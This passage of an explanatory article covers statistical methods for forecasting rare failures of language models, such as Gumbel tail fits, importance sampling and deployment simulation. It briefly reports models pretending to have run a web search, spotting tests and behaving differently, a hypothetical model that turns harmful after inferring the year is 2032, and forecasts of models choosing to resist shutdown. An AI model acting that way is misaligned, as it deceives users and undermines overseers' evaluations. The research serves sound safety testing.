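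Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity raised accuracy over handwritten prompts by an average of 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, another large model of that time. Individual results ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 12.5. The loss occurred when Bloom classified news, even though lower perplexity was associated with higher accuracy on that task (a correlation of −0.44). A correlation across a hundred paraphrases therefore doesn't guarantee that the three with the lowest perplexity will be good.

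The method needs no labeled answers, so it is an easy way to shorten a list of possible wordings. But it is a poor guide to whether an unusual demand will hold. Gonen and colleagues asked only for ordinary answers, such as a topic or a translation, and a prompt's perplexity measures how familiar the input is. For example, "Always tell customers to restart the router" and "Never tell customers to restart the router" are about equally familiar as English, but the second is much harder for the chatbot to follow.

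### Low perplexity with a wrong answer

Perplexity can also measure how well a model predicts a correct answer, but it can be very low even when the model gets the answer wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a wide class of language models, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model can copy arbitrarily long stretches of some endless string with near certainty, it copies some other long strings incorrectly, even though its perplexity on the correct copies of those strings is close to 1, the lowest possible value.

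The argument uses the example of a long string with one digit changed. The change is such a small share of the input that the model's output probabilities barely move, so the model writes the original string. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one wrong token barely raises it. In an invented example with 1,000 digits, the model gives 99.9% to each correct digit except the changed one, which gets 0.1%. The perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 if the model had given 99.9% to every correct digit.

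Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with some noise, on strings of zeros that ended in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the perplexity approached that of a string of only zeros. An answer about a router could hide a failure in the same way if one sentence recommended a restart and the other 300 words were harmless.

Besides the problem with averaging, perplexity penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a more accurate model can score worse. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%, while another is right 80% of the time but always gives its choice 99%. The first model's perplexity is 1.8 and the second's is 2.5.

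Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect while training a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings of familiar length, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment tested unfamiliar inputs rather than improbable outputs, but it is still a reason not to validate perplexity on ordinary requests and then rely on it for unusual ones.

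High perplexity can mislead too, because original text is hard to predict even when it is fluent. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and fluency in their study. In one example, a model fine-tuned to write about socks described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

### Looking at the decisive words

One remedy is to measure only the tokens that determine whether the model complied. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested how much such tokens contribute to differences in predictability. They gave four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters pairs of prompts built from sentences that differed in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The correct version should be more predictable to the model, and the difference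 should come mainly from the pronoun.

The decisive words mattered more than the others, but in the tests of pronouns and of nouns that had to be living things, they explained at most half of the difference in perplexity. Some of the rest came from full stops. On ambiguous sentences, the decisive words explained more of the difference, sometimes all of it. The share they explained was unrelated to accuracy on a task.

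Prins and colleagues conclude that models rely on cues other than the expected ones. The evidence allows a milder reading, because changing a word legitimately changes what is likely to follow it. For screening, the decisive token's probability is still more informative than an average over the whole text, but it cannot show that the model chose the token because of the instruction.

### Improbable or impossible?

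A very low probability also leaves open whether the demanded output is rare or makes no sense. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities of sentences describing possible and impossible events. They used 154 sets of English sentences and 40 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. One set began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". A patient or a guest could discover a cure, though it would be unusual, but a medication or a stamp could not. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

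| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible sentence was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 98% |
| Patient | Stamp | 97% |
| Patient | Medication | 79% |
| Guest | Stamp | 79% |
| Guest | Medication | 31% |

Accuracy in the last row is worse than guessing. "Medication" belongs to the subject of diseases and "guest" does not, and this association outweighed the fact that medications can't discover anything. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 43% across all the models, and larger models did not do better. Gemma 2 9B scored 17%, while the older Gemma 7B scored 41%. In a separate family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, training never raised accuracy above chance.

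The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can. Even so, it shows that a developer cannot use surprisal alone to tell an unusual demand from an absurd one. It also suggests a way steering can go wrong. A model pushed away from its usual answer may assign a higher probability to a related but nonsensical answer than to a sensible but unrelated one.

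The models may still represent the distinction internally. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues built vectors from pairs of sentences in different categories, using the same subtraction that produces a steering vector. They then measured how far new sentences lay along each vector. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these measurements distinguished probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events at least as accurately as sentence probabilities did, and often much more so. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead a model with related words.

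One comparison used Gemma 2 9B to predict how many people would call an event possible. Cleaning a road was possible according to 97% of people, and cleaning a cloud according to 5%. Predictions based on sentence probability were 62% and 57%, while those based on the vectors were 94% and 9%. The model may therefore have the knowledge even when sentence probabilities predict poorly, but using it requires access to the activations and a set of labeled sentence pairs.

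### What a few passed tests prove

No shortcut reliably predicts whether a model will comply with an instruction, so the main evidence has to come from trying it on real cases. A programmer can often trust a short program that passes a few varied tests. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, explain why the same trust is unsafe for a prompt. They took 70 tasks that either a program or a prompt could do, such as recognizing valid phone numbers, and had language models write ten programs and ten prompts for each. They then ran all 1,400 on about 100 cases per task. Most programs got everything right or everything wrong, but the prompts' success rates varied widely, with many just short of perfect.

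This invented example shows the effect. It assumes only three kinds of program or prompt exist and that each test case is drawn independently from real use.

| | Programs | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Never right | 48% | 10% |
| Right 80% of the time | 4% | 80% |
| Always right | 48% | 10% |
| Chance of being always right after three passes | 96% | 20% |
| Chance of being always right after ten passes | 99% | 54% |

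Almost every program that works once works every time, so one passed test is strong evidence that a program is reliable. But a prompt that works only 80% of the time still has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three tests in a row, so three passes do little to distinguish a good prompt from a perfect one.

A developer who knows nothing about how prompts usually perform might start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n tests with no failures, the expected success rate is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so ten passes in ten give 11/12, or 92%. The probability that the true rate is below x is then x¹¹, which equals 5% when x is 0.76, so the developer can be 95% sure only that the instruction holds more than 76% of the time. Raising that bound to 95% would take 58 passes in a row. Estimating the rate of much rarer failures requires a different method.

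Results from similar instructions can provide a better prior. If the developer counts each earlier result as one test of the new instruction, ten passes lead to these estimates:

| Earlier results with similar instructions | Expected success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 92% | 76% |
| Held in 19 of 20 cases | 94% | 86% |
| Held in 15 of 20 cases | 81% | 69% |

A better prior can therefore make the forecast less favorable. If similar instructions have often failed, ten passes look more like luck.

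Counting every earlier result in full overstates the evidence, because no two instructions are exactly alike. RAP, a method from Zheng and colleagues, finds tasks with similar wording, then picks the five earlier prompts whose successes and failures on those tasks best match the new prompt's. It gives an earlier prompt less weight if its record differs from the new prompt's test results, and counts each one as no more than 40 tests. In trials with 60 prompts, RAP predicted success rates more accurately than either a uniform prior or a prior based on all earlier prompts. Its advantage was smaller for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-4o-mini, because the stronger model's success rates were more like those of programs. RAP can also make mistakes when tasks are worded alike but prompts perform differently on them, as happened with chemistry and engineering questions.

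These calculations work only if the tests match real use. Vasileva found that a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail on it again, so ten runs of one question do not count as ten tests. The steps designed to be difficult need a separate tally, because mixing them with ordinary questions would give a success rate that applies to neither.

### Access, labels and the models tested

| Signal | What the developer needs | Where researchers tested it |
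|---|---|---|
| Probability of a forbidden word without the ban | Token probabilities or many sampled answers | One model with 7 billion parameters |
| Perplexity of the prompt | Token probabilities and sample inputs, but no labels | OPT and Bloom, from 2022 |
| Vectors that separate possible from impossible events | Activations and labeled sentence pairs | Models with up to 13 billion parameters |
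| Probes that predict a short answer | Activations and a set of earlier answers | Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Collapse points | The model's answers, and correct answers to compare them with | Four models, the newest from 2025, on school mathematics |
| Passed tests with a prior from similar prompts | Pass or fail results for the new prompt and many earlier ones | Mainly GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini |

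A company that uses a closed model through its ordinary interface may see only the answers, but it can still carry out all four steps, estimate the prior by sampling, find collapse points and count passes. These tests directly measure the model the company uses, so they remain useful even though the published figures come from small or older models. The indirect signals are riskier to apply to the strongest models of late 2026, because their value depends on a correlation that may have changed.

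## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur in use

A product may answer ten million requests, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still reach many users. Suppose a chatbot breaks an instruction once in 100,000 uses. The probability that 10,000 tests miss the failure is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%, yet ten million uses would produce about 100 failures.

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, a developer can be 95% sure only that its true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 tests would still produce no failures about 5% of the time (e⁻³). Ten million uses could therefore produce up to about 3,000 failures.

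Measuring a failure's rate also takes far more tests than seeing the failure once. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, about 300,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures, which requires about ten million tests, as many as the number of uses. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about models that reproduce passages from their training data.

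### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A single test shows only whether one answer failed. A query that fails 1% of the time will usually pass, and so will one that fails once in a billion times, although the first is much more dangerous. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of this difference. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior, and forecast how high that probability will get among many more queries:

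1. Collect a test set, such as 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries expected in use. Estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries with at least this score) = aψ + b.
4. For n queries in use, set the share to 1/n, find the score on the line and convert it back to a probability.

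The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel form, for which the line is straight. The logarithm of the highest elicitation probability then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

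| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. According to the forecast, however, a million queries will probably include one that fails about 7% of the time.

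Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influenced the curve as much as the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
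|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the Gumbel method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

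Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In 75% of cases in a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether any query would fail more than half the time. The forecasts never covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, the same ratio as ten million uses to 10,000 tests. Because each line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

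### Measuring a small probability with fewer answers

The method needs elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it chose the most probable token at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

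Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. The researchers sampled answers from a version of the model steered to misbehave more often, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. In a hypothetical example, if the steered model misbehaves in 100 of 500 answers, and each of those 100 is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated failure rate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would most likely contain no failures. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

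Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat any safeguard. The rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most extreme of 25 versions raised Phi-4's probability of harm from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the probability for the same question in other words.

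Even so, estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the highest risk among the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and, if the split was random, nearly every original request would have had reworded versions in both.

### Estimating without finding a trigger

Sometimes the failure depends on a rare input that nobody has thought to test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) compared two ways of estimating how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's most probable next token. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was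 allowed only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One raised the probability of each input token according to how much that token made the target more likely. The other changed the input one token at a time in a random walk toward inputs that made the target more likely, so it could also find tokens that had this effect in combination.

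The main alternative extrapolates from the model's activations without searching for an input that triggers the failure. It records the final activations for random inputs, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

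Both importance sampling methods beat extrapolation, which beat ordinary sampling. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The comparison makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

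Extrapolation may still have the advantage of not requiring an input that causes the failure. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes an imaginary model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A search would have to construct documents from 2032 convincing enough to trigger the failure. A method that examines the model's internals might detect the danger from inputs that only roughly resemble such documents. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods of this kind.

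Methods have improved since then but are still far from practical use. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true value for events 100 times too rare for ordinary sampling with similar compute. However, it works only on simple, untrained networks with random weights. Language models have billions of parameters, and the center says in *AlgZoo* that even matching ordinary sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

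### Choosing which prompts to test again

Most developers have a list of test prompts and a limited budget. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five tests, but a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. Testing every prompt 150 times is expensive, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) looks for a way to choose which prompts to test further among those that passed the first five tests.

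One study ran 5,694 safety prompts through two small models, five times each. It then trained a classifier to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, and used it to rank the prompts that had not failed. A separate run with 150 answers per prompt showed which of these prompts later failed.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that failed, with 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
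| Answers that failed, with 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in the later run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Share that failed among the highest-ranked tenth | 41% | 7.1% |
| Gain over choosing at random | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail. Retesting the highest-ranked tenth of prompts would have found 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, with 2.40 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma.

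Most hidden failures were outside the highest-ranked tenth, so a low-ranked prompt may still be unsafe. Some of the later failures may be the judge's mistakes. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly failed only one good answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe prompt would still have a 14% chance of at least one apparent failure in 150 answers.

Testing the riskiest prompts most often also distorts a simple average by giving those prompts more weight. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) handles unequal numbers of attempts by assuming that each question's success rate is drawn from a common distribution. It fits this distribution to the successes and attempts, then predicts how many questions a model will solve at least once in k tries. The same calculation would predict how many prompts will produce at least one failure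 in k tries.

### Does use resemble the test?

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. They then compared the resulting forecasts with counts of the same behaviors in real use after release.

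In the 13 cases where the comparison was possible and a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%). Tests made of prompts that had caused trouble before were right in only 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the true rate than an assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it was no better on average. Its advantage appeared mostly when rates had changed substantially.

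The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own conversations. This removed any difference in what users asked, but most of the largest errors remained. They conclude that the simulated environment, including its tools and sampling software, differed too much from the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

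Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less, at least between successive versions of one product. Even forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of only 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent conversations. A new feature that attracts different users could change the questions much more.

Models can also distinguish some artificial tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, which would bias even a forecast based on many tests.

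The simulation can also miss very rare misbehavior. Even if their audit noticed everything that appeared ten times or more in about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of answers. A behavior just below that rate would still occur nearly 300 times in ten million uses.

### Why a new instruction can invalidate a forecast

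The expected number of failures in N uses is

N × Σ P(query) × P(failure | query, instruction)

where the sum covers all possible queries. A new steering instruction can change the last factor for every query, even if users keep asking exactly the same things. For rare failures, the change can be large. An instruction that favored a failure by 20 to 1, as the Western Australian line favored the black swan, would raise its rate from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,000, or from 100 failures to 2,000 in ten million uses.

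An instruction can leave nearly all answers unchanged and still make an old forecast of the failure rate 20 times too low. A developer who compares ordinary answers could easily miss this. If only the failure rate changed, the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one, counting only whether an answer fails, would be about 0.0006 bits.

Broadwater and Broadwater gave 313 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B, with and without a short system instruction to refuse them. Without the instruction, 36 requests produced a failure in the first five answers and another 21 did so in the next twenty. With it, the numbers were 4 and 2. A forecast made under one condition would have been wrong by a factor of nearly ten under the other. This instruction made the model safer, but removing it or adding a conflicting one could make the model less safe. Grok's antisemitic replies after a change to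 its instructions show how serious the effect can be.

Not every change matters this much. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, found about the same failure rates when it replaced its ChatGPT-style system instruction with ones modeled on Claude and Gemini. But all three were general-purpose instructions that did not push the model toward unusual output, and the comparison used only 50 samples, too few to detect a change in the rate of a rare failure. Two of the models also failed every sycophancy test under every instruction, so their rates could not rise.

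Tests can miss even common problems. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool Claude Code to make answers less wordy. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A developer would need about 2,900 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level.

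### What to measure again

A developer who changes an instruction can usually keep the test queries but has to estimate their elicitation probabilities again. Multiplying the old forecast by the change in the average failure rate isn't enough, because the new instruction may also change which queries are riskiest and how steeply the tail rises. For the same reason, the developer has to update the ranking of prompts for repeated testing.

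A developer could also test a new instruction on saved conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with a different model. The earlier answers in each conversation would still have been generated under the old instruction, so this test would miss problems that build up over several turns.

The other settings should match those in actual use. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures became more common as the temperature rose, so a forecast made at one temperature may not hold at another. The judge and the wording of its prompt should stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13% to 38% depending on the prompt given to the same judge, so a developer who changed the instruction and the judge together could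 not tell which had caused a difference.

A developer who expects to change instructions often could forecast across many of them at once. Jones and colleagues took 100,000 system instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability, under any of them, that the model would choose a harmful option such as resisting shutdown. When no instruction in the test set had made the harmful option the more likely choice, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for forecasts based on a bell curve. This approach covers a new instruction only if it resembles those in the sample, so an unusually forceful one still needs its own test.

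Gradual release provides a further check. InfoQ reports that Anthropic now plans to introduce such changes gradually and run broader tests on each model. If a developer first applied a new instruction to 1% of ten million uses, or 100,000, a failure rate of one in 5,000 would produce about 20 failures in that group. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce one on average, with a 37% chance of seeing none.
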